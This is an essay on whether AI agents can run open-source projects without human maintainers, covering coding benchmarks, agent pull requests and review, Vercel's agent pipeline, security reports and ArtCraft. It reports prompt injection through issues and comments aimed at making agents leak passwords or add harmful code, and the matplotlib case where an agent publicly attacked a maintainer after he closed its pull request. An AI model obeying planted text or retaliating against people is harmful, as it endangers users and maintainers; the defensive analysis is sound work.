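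Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has tasks from more projects than version 1.1, including security patches, and stricter rules. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Six models that had scored between 47% and 55% on version 1.1 scored between 24% and 46% on version 2.0, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra second at 42.8%. Models that score similarly on smaller changes evidently differ more on larger ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

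The share of changes a maintainer would merge is at least as high as that 49.1% score, because a change that clears every blocker can score at most 100%. The share is higher if some of those changes lose points for style. The best public model therefore fails at most about half of these tasks, which are hard by design and require much larger changes than METR's typical 17-line patch. Maintainers also normally ask for corrections, and FrontierCode doesn't measure how many failures a second attempt would fix.

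### Agents that contribute on their own

Some developers let an agent choose its own issues and send pull requests to other people's projects. They often begin their accounts with the number of pull requests merged, which means little without the number of attempts.

*One Week, 50 PRs*, written by an agent called Bob, reports that Bob opened 50 pull requests for ActivityWatch, a time-tracking program, in a week of February 2026, and that 36 were merged. But Bob's creator maintains ActivityWatch, so these changes went to someone who already trusted the agent and could direct it. *I Sent 240 PRs to Open Source Repos Using an AI Agent*, by zk0x, reports that an agent sent 240 pull requests to more than 30 repositories in a week of May 2026. Maintainers merged 72 (30%) and rejected 90. Three repositories accounted for 82% of the merges, which leaves about 13 for all the others. *ClawOSS* describes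 an agent meant to contribute around the clock without people, and lists more than 32 pull requests in 23 repositories and one merge.

Maintainers may never have looked at some agents' changes, so better code might not have helped much. In *How I Used Agentic Engineering to Become a Top 5% Contributor*, dparkmit describes a week of agent-written pull requests that got no reviews or comments. After having Claude survey 18 projects to find where an unknown contributor would have the best chance, dparkmit moved to Dify and had 19 pull requests merged in 25 days. The person's choice of project mattered at least as much as the agent's programming.

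Agents that control a project wouldn't have to wait for human review. In Kraishan's data, the median Claude Code pull request waited 12.6 hours for its first human review, while an agent could respond within minutes. But these agents would also have no people to reject their changes, as people did with 90 of zk0x's 240.

### Agents reviewing agents

The obvious replacement for a human reviewer is another agent. An agent that reviews its own change may repeat the reasoning behind any mistake, because that reasoning is still in its context. Developers therefore start a separate session that sees the request, the code and the change but not the first agent's reasoning. The first agent revises the change to address the reviewer's objections, and the two repeat this until the reviewer has none left. *Developer Runs 5 Autonomous AI Agents to Manage Open Source Repos* describes a setup for about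 ten repositories in which one agent checks for new pull requests every 15 minutes and reviews each from five angles. The system found two security holes in its first 24 hours.

These successes show that automatic review catches some real faults. Judging whether it is good enough also requires knowing how many faults it misses and how many good changes it rejects. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewing models did barely better than chance on these two measures combined, and most of them accepted at least 77% of the wrong solutions.

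More rounds of review help less than one might expect. If each review lets through 77% of wrong changes and the reviews are independent, it takes nine to get the share below 10% (0.77⁹ ≈ 9.5%). If each review also rejects 10% of correct changes, only 39% of the correct ones pass all nine (0.9⁹). And the reviews won't be independent if they come from the same model. If that model can't recognise 30% of its own mistakes, at least 30% will get through, however many fresh sessions review them. Greptile, a company that sells automatic review, argues that if most contributors use the same agent with the same prompts, their contributions will resemble each other, and a project will lose the variety of viewpoints that helps open source find bugs.

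A reviewer built on another company's model may catch faults that the first model misses, though models trained on much the same code probably miss some of the same ones. Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion should help more. Two members of Ferdous and colleagues' team independently examined 94 of the potential breaking changes their program had flagged, and one confirmed 90 while the other confirmed 88. A project could run a program like this on every change, along with its own tests and the FrontierCode check that new tests fail on the old code. These checks work equally well whichever model wrote the change, but they don't catch faults that nobody has thought to describe.

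Anthropic's own practice still includes human review. *An Alarm Clock and an Acceptance Check Can Maintain a Codebase* (2026) reports on an experiment by Boris Cherny, whose team had Claude run daily maintenance routines on its apps. Over several weeks the routines opened 388 pull requests, and 180 had passed both automatic and human review when Cherny described the experiment. The other 208 may have been waiting or rejected. The account omits the most useful number, which is how many changes the automatic reviewer approved and a person then stopped.

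An automatic reviewer doesn't have to be perfect to replace a person, because people are inconsistent too. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the patches their projects had once merged. For small, routine changes with good tests, agents could probably do without the last human check now, if the project can quickly undo a bad release. For larger changes, the evidence suggests they still need it. FrontierCode's grader can apply a maintainer's standards because the maintainer spent a week writing them down for that one task. In a project without people, a reviewing agent would have to infer those standards from the existing code, and as agents wrote more of that code, it would increasingly be judging agents' work against code that other agents had already accepted.

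Maintainers also refuse changes that work. In Greptile's data, the maintainers of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, merged 35% of refactorings but only 9% of new features. Some of the rejected features were surely broken or duplicates, but others may have worked and still not belonged in the project. A reviewer that only looks for defects would have accepted those.

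## Handling users, dependency changes and security reports

In a public project, users file issues, dependencies change and outsiders report security holes whether or not the maintainers are ready, whereas a benchmark gives an agent its next task only when the agent is ready. Agents that ran a project alone would have to keep up with this work for three years and decline some of it.

### How a backlog grows

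If a project starts with B requests waiting, receives λ new ones each month and can settle at most μ, with λ greater than μ, then B + (λ − μ)t requests are waiting after t months. A project that receives 100 requests a month and settles 90 falls behind by 10 a month, or 360 in three years. The backlog keeps growing at that pace until one of the two rates changes.

A project also needs some spare capacity, because requests come in bursts. In the simplest model from queueing theory, with random arrivals and a single worker, a request takes 1/(μ − λ) months on average from arrival to settlement, where μ is the number of requests the project can settle a month and λ is the number that arrive. If the project can settle 100 a month, the average is about three days when 90 arrive and a month when 99 arrive.

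Agents raise both the rate at which users submit issues and pull requests and the rate at which maintainers can prepare answers and fixes. In a made-up example, a person has time to approve 120 of these answers and fixes a month.

| | No agents | Agents on both sides, a person approves | Agents on both sides, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requests per month | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Results the project can prepare | 90 | 600 | 600 |
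| Results a person can approve | 120 | 120 | no limit |
| Requests settled per month | 90 | 120 | 200 |
| Growth of the backlog in a year | 120 | 960 | 0 |

With agents on both sides and a person approving, the backlog grows eight times as fast as it did without agents. Removing the approval step stops the growth, but some of the agents' fixes will be faulty and lead to new bug reports. If λ requests arrive from outside each month, every request leads to a change, and a share p of changes causes another report, the agents have to handle λ/(1 − p) requests a month. With 200 outside requests and Brooks's estimate of 20 to 50 percent for p, the total is 250 to 400. Agents that can handle 600 would fall behind only if more than two thirds of their changes caused new reports, so speed is unlikely to limit them. The bigger worry is that agents can also shrink the backlog by closing issues without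 helping anyone.

Agents have added more to some kinds of incoming requests than to others. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 popular projects. A language model labelled the reports, and people settled the cases where a second model disagreed. Reports with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because people often don't mention that they used AI. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of the pull requests in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026). Two thirds of the pull requests in that study linked to an issue, so agents sorting incoming work can't rely on disclosure or a missing issue link to spot careless contributions.

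### From an issue to a released fix

When an issue arrives, a maintainer first triages it by deciding whether it is a bug, a feature request, a question or a duplicate, and how urgent it is. If it is a bug, the maintainer tries to reproduce it, usually with a short program that triggers it. The maintainer then replies to the user and may ask for missing details. After the fix is merged and released, the maintainer closes the issue, ideally once the user has confirmed that the problem is gone. When GitHub surveyed more than 500 maintainers, 60% wanted AI to help with triage and 30% with finding duplicates, but they also wanted it not to intervene unless asked.

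Vercel, a web hosting company, has handed most of these steps to agents for its AI SDK, a library for building programs that use AI models. Programmers download it more than 20 million times a week. According to *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026), the project was getting over 100 new issues a month and had to keep up with changes in AI models, web frameworks and other tools. By late June 2026 it had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests.

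Vercel gave each job its own agent, with separate instructions and tests, because one agent with many skills would have been harder to maintain. There are agents for classifying issues, reproducing bugs, fixing them, reviewing pull requests, analysing and building features, updating documentation, and copying changes to older versions of the library (backporting). On 24 July a user asked for a way to exclude certain websites when a program searches the web through OpenAI, and the request went through these steps:

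1. The classifier labelled it a feature request and gave its reasons.
2. The analysis agent wrote a small program that looked for the option, and its failure confirmed that the option didn't exist. The agent then wrote a specification and checked that it fitted the library's design and wouldn't break existing programs.
3. The implementation agent wrote the code, ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked, and opened a pull request with the result as evidence.
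4. The review agent found no problems and rated the risk of side effects as low.
5. Lars Grammel read the evidence and the code, and merged the change.
6. An agent prepared the same change for two older versions. It conflicted with the code of the oldest one, and the agent had a fix ready 17 minutes later. Grammel reviewed and merged both.

After about four weeks, the agents were writing 25 to 35% of the pull requests merged each week. Open issues fell from 1,022 in late June to 844 in early August, and open bugs fell by about a quarter. If roughly 150 new issues arrived in those six weeks, the project closed about 330. At that pace, the backlog would take another seven months to clear if the remaining issues were no harder.

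Grammel and Dodds write that the system closes 70 to 80% of issues, but their detailed figure is its share of closed issues, which was over 75% in July. They don't say how many of these closures were fixes, answers or duplicates, or how many users came back with the same problem. Average closing times can mislead in a similar way, because they leave out issues that nobody has closed. In an older count of the same project, Ecosyste.ms found 949 new issues in a year and an average closing time of about one month. If every issue had closed that quickly, only about 80 would have been open at a time.

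In Vercel's system, a person on the team still approves every merge and reviews riskier changes more closely, so a new public function gets a thorough review and a documentation fix a quick glance. When an agent produces the wrong thing, people change its instructions or add a test. When a run fails because a password or service was missing, they supply it. They have also deliberately kept some work for themselves. In a human-free project, agents would have to do all of this, including repairing the agents that had just failed.

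Agents for the web framework Astro reproduce a bug, suggest a fix and ask the user who reported it to try the fix before any maintainer looks. Astro's creator, Fred Schott, said in *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) that for five years issues had come in faster than the team could handle them, and that this had changed within six months. Agents without maintainers would need this kind of outside feedback, which also helped in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. But the user can confirm only that their own problem is gone, and the fix may have broken someone else's program.

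Measurements of how well agents answer users are less encouraging. CodeAssistBench uses real GitHub issues, with a model playing the user who asks for help. *ReConMem* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this benchmark to test a memory system that links a conversation to the parts of the code it mentions. The system answered 27.6% of the cases correctly, 44.0% partly correctly and about 28% incorrectly. When given the full conversation instead, the model answered 23.5% correctly. The experiment compares memory systems rather than models, so the strongest agents may do better. It also can't show whether real users would have been satisfied, and Grammel and Dodds report no satisfaction ratings either.

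AI seems to help more with reproducing a bug than with writing the report. Liu and colleagues found that reports in which AI had helped reproduce the bug had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, which would turn a 50% chance into 69%. Help with writing the report made no clear difference. But maintainers rejected 23.5% of reproducers made by AI, compared with 5.1% of others. An agent that relies on a faulty reproducer could try to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or tell a user that a real bug isn't there. This has had little testing with users so far, since AI was involved in only 3.4% of maintainers' replies in 2026, up from 0.07% in 2024.

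### Why untouched code stops working

The date library that rejects 29 February could break even if nobody changed its code. A government might change its daylight-saving rules, which would make the library convert times wrongly. A new version of the programming language might remove a function the library uses. Or a dependency might rename a function, and everyone who installed the newest versions of both would get an error.

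Maintainers can delay adapting to breaking changes by pinning, which means requiring an exact old version of each dependency. The project then misses security fixes, and sooner or later its users need another library that only works with a newer version of a pinned dependency. If a project has 40 dependencies and each makes a breaking change every two years, the maintainers have to deal with 60 such changes in three years.

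Programs already handle the simplest part of dependency changes, which is proposing updates. GitHub's Dependabot opens a pull request when a dependency has a new version, and with its default settings it can flood a repository with them, according to GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced*. GitHub has added a default delay of three days for ordinary updates, so that someone can find problems in a new release before other projects adopt it. An agent that installed every update immediately would be among the first to run a release that an attacker had tampered with. Security fixes should go in much faster than ordinary updates, because waiting leaves known vulnerabilities open.

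Changing a dependency's version number is easy, but adapting code that no longer works with the new version is harder. SWE-CI doesn't test whether agents can do this, because its tasks exclude dependency changes. Ferdous and colleagues found that agents did worse than people at routine upkeep, which often includes dependency updates, so there is some reason for caution.

Backports are a similar job in the other direction, since the agent has to fit a change to an older version of the code. Vercel's team used to skip many of them because resolving the conflicts took too much effort. Agents now write more than half of the pull requests merged each week into version 6 of the AI SDK. In Techstrong TV's *AI Agents Ease Open Source Maintainer Burdens*, Valkey maintainer Madelyn Olson also describes using agents for backports. But an agent preparing a backport already has a working version of the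 change to copy from, and at Vercel a person checks the result.

Agents can probably handle most updates that fail visibly, because the error points to the code that needs changing. Changes that cause no error are harder. If a dependency starts reading the year "30" as 2030 instead of 1930, programs that use it still run, and their tests pass unless one of them checks such a date.

### Security reports and their deadlines

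Security reports have increased more sharply than ordinary issues. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week and less popular projects about one a month. By 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once, often from people who couldn't answer questions about what they had found.

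Since then, more of the reports have proved correct. Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine that the main problem shifted in spring 2026 from poor reports to too many genuine ones. Liu and colleagues trace the same shift at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project ended its reward programme for vulnerability reports in January 2026, after the share of reports it could confirm fell below 5%. By April the share was back up to about 16%, and in October curl's maintainer described the reports as high in both volume and quality. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities gained 88,601 entries by 29 October 2026, 125% more than a year earlier, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*.

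Even a false security report takes time to rule out. For example, a report might describe a way to delete system files through a program that only administrators can run. Administrators can already delete those files, so there is no vulnerability. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) estimates that such a report can take hours to days to evaluate. At one working day each, 200 reports arriving together would occupy one person for 40 weeks.

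GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried to do more of this work before the reports reached maintainers. Their pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). It used a system codenamed MDASH, which indexes a codebase, maps where an attacker could get in, and looks for vulnerabilities with several AI models (Microsoft, *Defense at AI speed*, 2026).

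Further details come from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. After a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then spent about two days per project confirming by hand that the problems were real and working out how to fix them. An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 to 60 minutes to understand a security report before starting on a fix. At that rate, 2,000 raw findings would take at least 1,000 hours to read, while 99 would take 50 to 99 hours.

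The maintainers still had to apply the fixes, check that nothing else broke, and publish a release. By 15 November they had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities (56%) but released only 14 of the fixes. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. The security company Trail of Bits found a similar gap in its running count for 70 codebases, where maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of 2,036 potential bugs (23%) and fixes for another 213 were waiting. Some of the remaining reports may have been wrong. Anthropic, which also reports vulnerabilities to projects, notes that even a released patch may not be widely installed.

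Security fixes usually have a deadline. Someone who finds a vulnerability usually reports it privately and keeps it secret for a fixed time, often 90 days, so that the maintainers can release a fix. After that, the finder may publish the details even if there is no fix. The time is much shorter if attackers are already using the vulnerability, and some laws add reporting duties. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that secrecy now protects users less because agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack. One such clue is a fix that is visible in the repository but not yet released.

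Agents should be good at meeting these deadlines. They can start within minutes and, unlike Netty's maintainer, don't have to fit the work around a job. They can also look for vulnerabilities before anyone else does. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how staff scanned 230 repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Agents would still need someone or something to do what the seven researchers did. The reviewing models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were right only about half the time, and a mistaken verdict on a vulnerability either leaves users exposed or leads to a needless release. Agents would also need administrator access to the repository, because private reports on GitHub go only to accounts that have it.

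### Text that misleads an agent

Agents that respond to the public can be manipulated by the text they read in ways that human maintainers mostly can't. A model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. Someone can therefore write an issue, comment or linked page that looks like an ordinary request but contains text meant to make the agent, for example, reveal a password or add harmful code.

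Vercel treats everything from outside as a possible attack. Each agent runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that contains only the passwords needed for its task, and a separate layer limits which parts of the internet it can reach. A misled agent can still propose something harmful, but it can do little damage by itself. As a last defence, a person approves every merge.

A human-free project would have to replace that person. It could allow only agents that never read strangers' messages to publish releases, and have them rely on tests and automatic checks. These agents would still have to read code written by other agents that a stranger's message may have misled, so the separation isn't complete.

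Small risks also add up over three years. A project with 100 new issues a month gets 3,600 in that time. If one in a thousand were a serious attack and the defences stopped 90% of those, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 30%. A popular project attracts more attacks, and an attacker who fails can try again with different wording.

### Deciding what to refuse

A project can't simply do everything its users ask. One user of the date library wants "03/04" to mean 4 March, and another wants it to mean 3 April. An agent could satisfy both by adding an option. After ten such decisions, the library has ten on/off options with 1,024 possible combinations, and every later change has to work with every combination. This happens even though each request was reasonable, the tests passed each time, and the queue got shorter.

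Vercel's analysis agent checks whether a feature fits the library's design, but Grammel and Dodds leave people to decide whether the project should have it, because community requests may not match the project's goals. Schott's newer project, Flue, closes all outside pull requests and turns proposed features into discussions. Olson wants agents to take over repetitive work so that Valkey's maintainers can concentrate on the project's direction. All three use agents to give people more time for these decisions.

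Much of what maintainers know about which changes suit their project isn't written down. In *Systematically finding bugs in Python C extensions (575+ confirmed so far)*, someone who has reported hundreds of bugs with the help of agents writes that it is now clear which fixes the maintainers of many projects will accept, but that this is still unclear for CPython, the main version of Python, and the simplest solution is to ask. If agents had taken over a project, they would have no maintainers to ask.

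*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) presents a benchmark for some of this knowledge. It tests whether agents' fixes for 495 issues respect 1,787 design constraints. Respecting these constraints is closer to a maintainer's judgement than passing tests. But someone has already decided that each issue deserves a fix, and the benchmark doesn't cover how dozens of such decisions fit together.

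The longer runs also don't test whether agents can keep a project's direction coherent for months by themselves. People set the priorities for OpenAI's Codex-written product and write the specifications at StrongDM. Vercel's system had been running for only four weeks, with a person approving each change.

Maintainers could write down the project's purpose and limits at the handover for the agents to follow. Agents might keep to those limits better than people, since repeated requests for the same feature don't wear them down. Cobra's maintainers, who deliberately change their library slowly, could probably write such a document. But a project's purpose sometimes has to change. In Coelho and Valente's study, the two most common reasons projects failed were that a competitor replaced them or that they were no longer needed. Agents that kept strictly to the old limits might refuse a change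 that could have saved the project.

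## Attracting contributors and earning users' trust

A project that people hand over to agents already has users, and it has to keep more than half of them to pass the three-year test. Whether they stay will depend partly on what they got from its former human maintainers.

Open-source projects may have built communities mainly to get labour. Volunteers fixed bugs and answered questions because few projects could pay anyone. In that case, if agents do this work equally well, users lose nothing when the volunteers leave. But users may also rely on the people themselves. A company that builds on a library wants someone who knows it well to still care about it in two years, and wants a person to argue with when a decision goes wrong.

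If the labour view is right, we should expect users to switch to whichever copy of a program works best, and a project with enough agents shouldn't need outside contributors. If the reliance view is right, we should expect users to be wary of a program that no person takes responsibility for, even if the program is good.

### Three hundred contributors in six weeks

People will at least join a project whose first code came from agents. ArtCraft is a suite of free apps that imitate commercial software. A team of four released PhotoCraft, which imitates Photoshop, on 30 September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Freie KI-Nachbauten*). Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted 12 apps aimed at products from Adobe, Microsoft, Autodesk and Avid. After 12 days, the apps had 11,760 commits and 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of the commits named an AI model as co-author.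 By then, 876 outsiders had opened pull requests and 2,075 had filed issues.

Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch, two university researchers, followed 13 of the apps until 13 November and reported their results in a preprint dated 4 December 2026. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) summarises the results. The first seven apps averaged about 300 commit authors each after six weeks. Their comparison group, the ten most-starred GitHub projects from each year between 2014 and 2020, took about three years to reach 300.

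That comparison probably exaggerates how strong ArtCraft's community is. In 2014 a newcomer had to learn a codebase before changing it, but an agent can now navigate half a million lines, the average for the first seven apps, in minutes. Many contributors also didn't stay long enough to learn much. Cornelißen found that 137 of PhotoCraft's 310 contributors had made exactly one commit by mid-October. Anyone who contributed to several apps would also count once in each average.

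Publicity brought many of the outside contributors. Discussions on forums such as Hacker News raised outside activity slightly. After Ars Technica, Gizmodo and other outlets reported on the project in October, outside activity rose from 500 to about 1,500 commits and pull requests a day within four days, then slowly declined. Six weeks is too short to show how many people stay after the coverage ends, and an ordinary project, such as a library that reads dates, wouldn't get that coverage.

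To detect agents' work, Sobania and Briesch looked for traces like those Popescu and colleagues used, and for agents named as a commit's author or co-author. They counted a whole pull request as an agent's if it contained one such commit. They treated contributors as part of the team from the first sign that they had permission to sort issues, and everyone else except bots as outsiders. By these measures, agents wrote almost all of the initial code, and outsiders then took over most of the work.

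The measured shares are minimums because they exclude agents that leave no trace. By 12 October, almost none of the core team's work on the first seven apps carried a trace. The team may have begun writing more by hand or stopped crediting its agents, and the data don't show which.

Bug fixes made up 30% to 40% of all commits and pull requests, up to twice the comparison projects' initial share. Sobania and Briesch think generated code needs more fixing. That is plausible, but they identified fixes partly by titles beginning with "fix:", and agents may use such labels more consistently than people did in 2014. An imitation of Photoshop also has an unusual number of potential bugs, because users can report every difference from the original as one. The figures aren't divided by author, so they don't show whether people or agents made the fixes.

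The study has other gaps that matter for a project without people. It counts how many pull requests were opened but not how many the team merged, and it doesn't examine review or count users. Sobania and Briesch concede that ArtCraft is a special case, because Adobe's designers had already decided what a photo editor should do, so contributors could agree on a goal without anyone having to set one.

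### One person at the gate

All these contributors joined a project that had people in charge. Cornelißen sampled 100 of the 1,725 pull requests that PhotoCraft merged between 8 and 14 October. An account belonging to Brandon Thomas of the ArtCraft team had merged 99 of them. At five minutes each, 1,725 reviews would take 144 of the week's 168 hours, so Thomas can't have read every change closely. The project doesn't publish how it divides the checking between agents, tests and people. PhotoCraft is human-steered in this report's terms, so it provides no evidence about whether outsiders would contribute to a project in which an agent makes the final decision.

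The team seems to have become more careful about what agents may do. Malo and colleagues found instruction files in early October that had agents work on their own and ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets. By 7 December, according to Rupture Brief Tech, PhotoCraft's file required agents to ask a person before any step that a later commit can't undo, including merging a change.

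### What users and testers found

The apps attracted contributors long before they were good enough to replace the originals. Popular AI (2026) tested the suite in October for its *ArtCraft review* and advised most professionals not to switch yet. PhotoCraft could handle basic and moderate photo editing, and VectorCraft, the imitation of Illustrator, could handle ordinary drawing. The apps for motion graphics and page layout had many familiar commands but failed at professional work. Joe Foley, in Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones*, found the apps small and easy to install but concluded that they couldn't yet replace Photoshop or Premiere.

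InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that Thomas expected to match Adobe's apps almost completely within a month, and later said on Hacker News that the clones were nowhere near ready. The project's roadmap put it at 45% ready for real work, with 2,300 to 4,100 hours of agents' work to go. Ten agents running day and night would finish that in 10 to 17 days, so labour would hardly be a constraint if the estimate were right. Probably, though, nobody can yet list all the work that remains. The team also kept starting new apps. ArtCraft's *Crafting Apps* page listed seven in early October, all in early alpha or in development, and by late November ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools* listed seventeen.

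Estimates of PhotoCraft's readiness fell after people began using it. The team first counted how many of Photoshop's features it offered. As users reported problems, the team began to estimate separately how well it did real work. One problem on the October roadmap was that Photoshop couldn't reliably open files that PhotoCraft had saved in Photoshop's own format. An agent can test this with sample files, but it doesn't have files like a designer's ten-year-old project with an unusual combination of layers.

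Even with unlimited agents, then, a project needs outsiders to try the software on their own files and report what goes wrong, though it has less need for their code. Contributors who use agents also pay for the models that write their changes. This may have saved ArtCraft's team a good deal of money, although nobody has published the amount.

### Projects that turn contributions away

Agents have also brought new contributors to older projects. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) compares fixes to Linux kernel code more than 180 days old across two quarters. Fixes by first-time authors rose from 258 to 3,149, and made up 38% of the total in the later quarter. Contributors declared AI use in 30% of all these fixes, and actual use was probably higher. The kernel's maintainers later abandoned the tag for declaring AI use because it was unreliable.

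Someone still has to read these changes. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* finds that the number maintainers flagged as slop (low-quality generated work) began to rise in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Their reasons ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". The decline since May may be because agents improved or because more projects stopped accepting such changes.

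RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026) is a conversation sponsored by the software company Red Hat. In it, Red Hat manager Jason Brooks argues that writing code now takes almost no effort, but getting another person to accept it still takes a lot. Brian Proffitt, also a manager at Red Hat, describes adding "human speed bumps", which are questions on the pull request form that ask whether AI wrote the patch and with what prompt.

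Other maintainers have gone further:

- The developers of tldraw, a library for building online whiteboards, refuse outside pull requests, as does Fred Schott's Flue.
- Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from first-time contributors, according to Cornelißen.
- QGIS, a mapping program, adopted a rule on 7 October 2026 that allows no AI-assisted code at all. Contributors who break it can expect the maintainers to take their code out again.

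These policies reflect different views of what outside contributors should provide. If maintainers can have their own agent write a change in minutes, an outsider's code saves them little work, and they still have to review it. Flue's switch to discussions lets it take outsiders' ideas without their code. QGIS still wants outsiders' code, but only if a person wrote it. That ban would also affect a project run by agents elsewhere. If its agents found a bug in QGIS, they could report it but not contribute the fix, so they would have to work around the bug or maintain their own patched copy.

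A community can also collapse because agents do its work well. Hobbyists used to spend years reconstructing the source code of old video games from the finished programs. AI can now do much of this, since a computer can check each piece against the original. On 15 October 2026 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, 404 Media reported that month. Reconstructions were arriving faster than ever, but the members had apparently valued doing the work together, which shouldn't have mattered on the labour view.

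*Radical thoughtfulness* (Pagurek, 2026), written after a meeting of people who build open-source tools for artists, compares this with knitting, which people kept doing for pleasure and company after machines took over the trade. Pagurek doesn't find the comparison reassuring, because few people can put that much time into a hobby. It is even less reassuring for a project with no people in charge, because someone who contributes to spend time with other people has little reason to choose it, though someone who needs a bug fixed still might.

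### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping and included details it had collected about his earlier contributions. It later posted an apology. The person who had set up the agent eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before the agent published it.

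Matplotlib's maintainers could have made the improvement in less time than it takes to guide a beginner through it. They left it undone because a person who makes one easy change may come back and eventually help run the project. That makes sense only if they expected to need people later. A project run by agents wouldn't need new maintainers, so it could stop leaving easy tasks for beginners. But users would then lose a common way to get to know the project well enough to defend it or take it over.

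The dispute also shows a risk to users' trust that code review doesn't cover. MJ Rathbun had no authority over matplotlib, so the maintainers could close its pull request. An agent in charge of a project would answer complaints in the project's name, and might do so thousands of times in three years. The agents could reverse a bad commit but couldn't take back an insult that a user had already read. Allowing agents to reply only in the project's own issue tracker, and having a second agent check each reply for personal remarks, would reduce the risk. Nobody has published long-term results for such a check.

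### Whether users follow the code or the people

Agents can now copy a program and keep changing it, or rebuild it without using its code, so one could test the two views by offering users the same software from different sources. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) describes how seriously some developers took this threat. In February, tldraw's developers suggested moving their tests to a private repository, in case someone used them to have an agent rebuild the product. Steve Ruiz of tldraw later called the idea mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, did close its source in April.

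Copying open-source code was never the hard part, as Bleasel points out, so its value must have come from other things: the ability to read and fix it, the community, a hosted version, and maintainers who had spent years on the problem. Agents that take over a project can keep its code open for others to read and fix, and a sponsor could pay for hosting. The main loss in a handover is the maintainers' experience.

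There are few figures on how many people use such copies, and only some of these alternatives are known to come from agents. The table's install counts are yearly figures for 2026 from Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, and cover only users who share their data.

| Alternative | What it copies or replaces | Part played by agents | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,600 forks of PhotoCraft | PhotoCraft, including its code | Unknown, probably common | None above nine stars after two weeks, against about 61,800 for PhotoCraft |
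| ArtCraft's first 12 apps | Products from Adobe, Microsoft, Autodesk and Avid | Wrote almost all the initial code | 4.1 million file downloads by mid-October, including automatic updates |
| Bruno | Postman, a tool for testing web services | Unknown; started before ChatGPT | 75,820 installs, 54% of Postman's |
| AppFlowy | Notion, a tool for notes and planning | Unknown | 2.4% of Notion's installs |

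The forks of PhotoCraft come closest to a direct test, because each began with the same code as the original. People stayed with the original, as the reliance view predicts. But most of these forks exist only to send changes back, and Cornelißen found only one being developed in a different direction. That fork, lanczarus, removes the app's AI features and usage tracking. After eight days it had one commit of its own and was 2,077 commits behind PhotoCraft. Users may have preferred PhotoCraft because it was improving by about 250 commits a day, so the labour view explains their choice just as well. The test would be more informative if PhotoCraft's development slowed or its team left.

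ArtCraft's downloads show that people will try software from a team that wrote little of it by hand, but not how many kept using it, since one person can account for many downloads. Bruno's success against Postman shows that users do switch products, though Postman's installs also more than doubled between 2019 and 2026. Malo and colleagues found 575 possible open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products, a third of them created since February 2025, and call this number an upper bound. In a smaller sample, the newer alternatives had a median of 4 contributors, compared with 167 for those that predate ChatGPT. This suggests that ArtCraft's 300 authors per app are unusual among recent projects. It doesn't prove that the newer projects are weaker, since older ones have had longer to recruit.

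The strongest support for the labour view comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site where programmers used to ask strangers for help. Malo and colleagues report that monthly questions fell from 112,934 in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. The decline had started years before ChatGPT, so AI didn't cause all of it. But most people had evidently come for answers and had little loyalty to the people who gave them. Users of a library who want to know how a function works will probably accept a correct answer from an agent just as readily.

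A programmer can try an answer immediately and forget where it came from. But a company that depends on a library also depends on decisions its maintainers haven't made yet, and since it can't test those in advance, it has to judge whoever will make them. An agent-run project could earn that trust with a long record of timely fixes and careful releases, but it would have no such record at the handover. Nobody seems to have asked users whether they would depend on a library that they knew no person ran.

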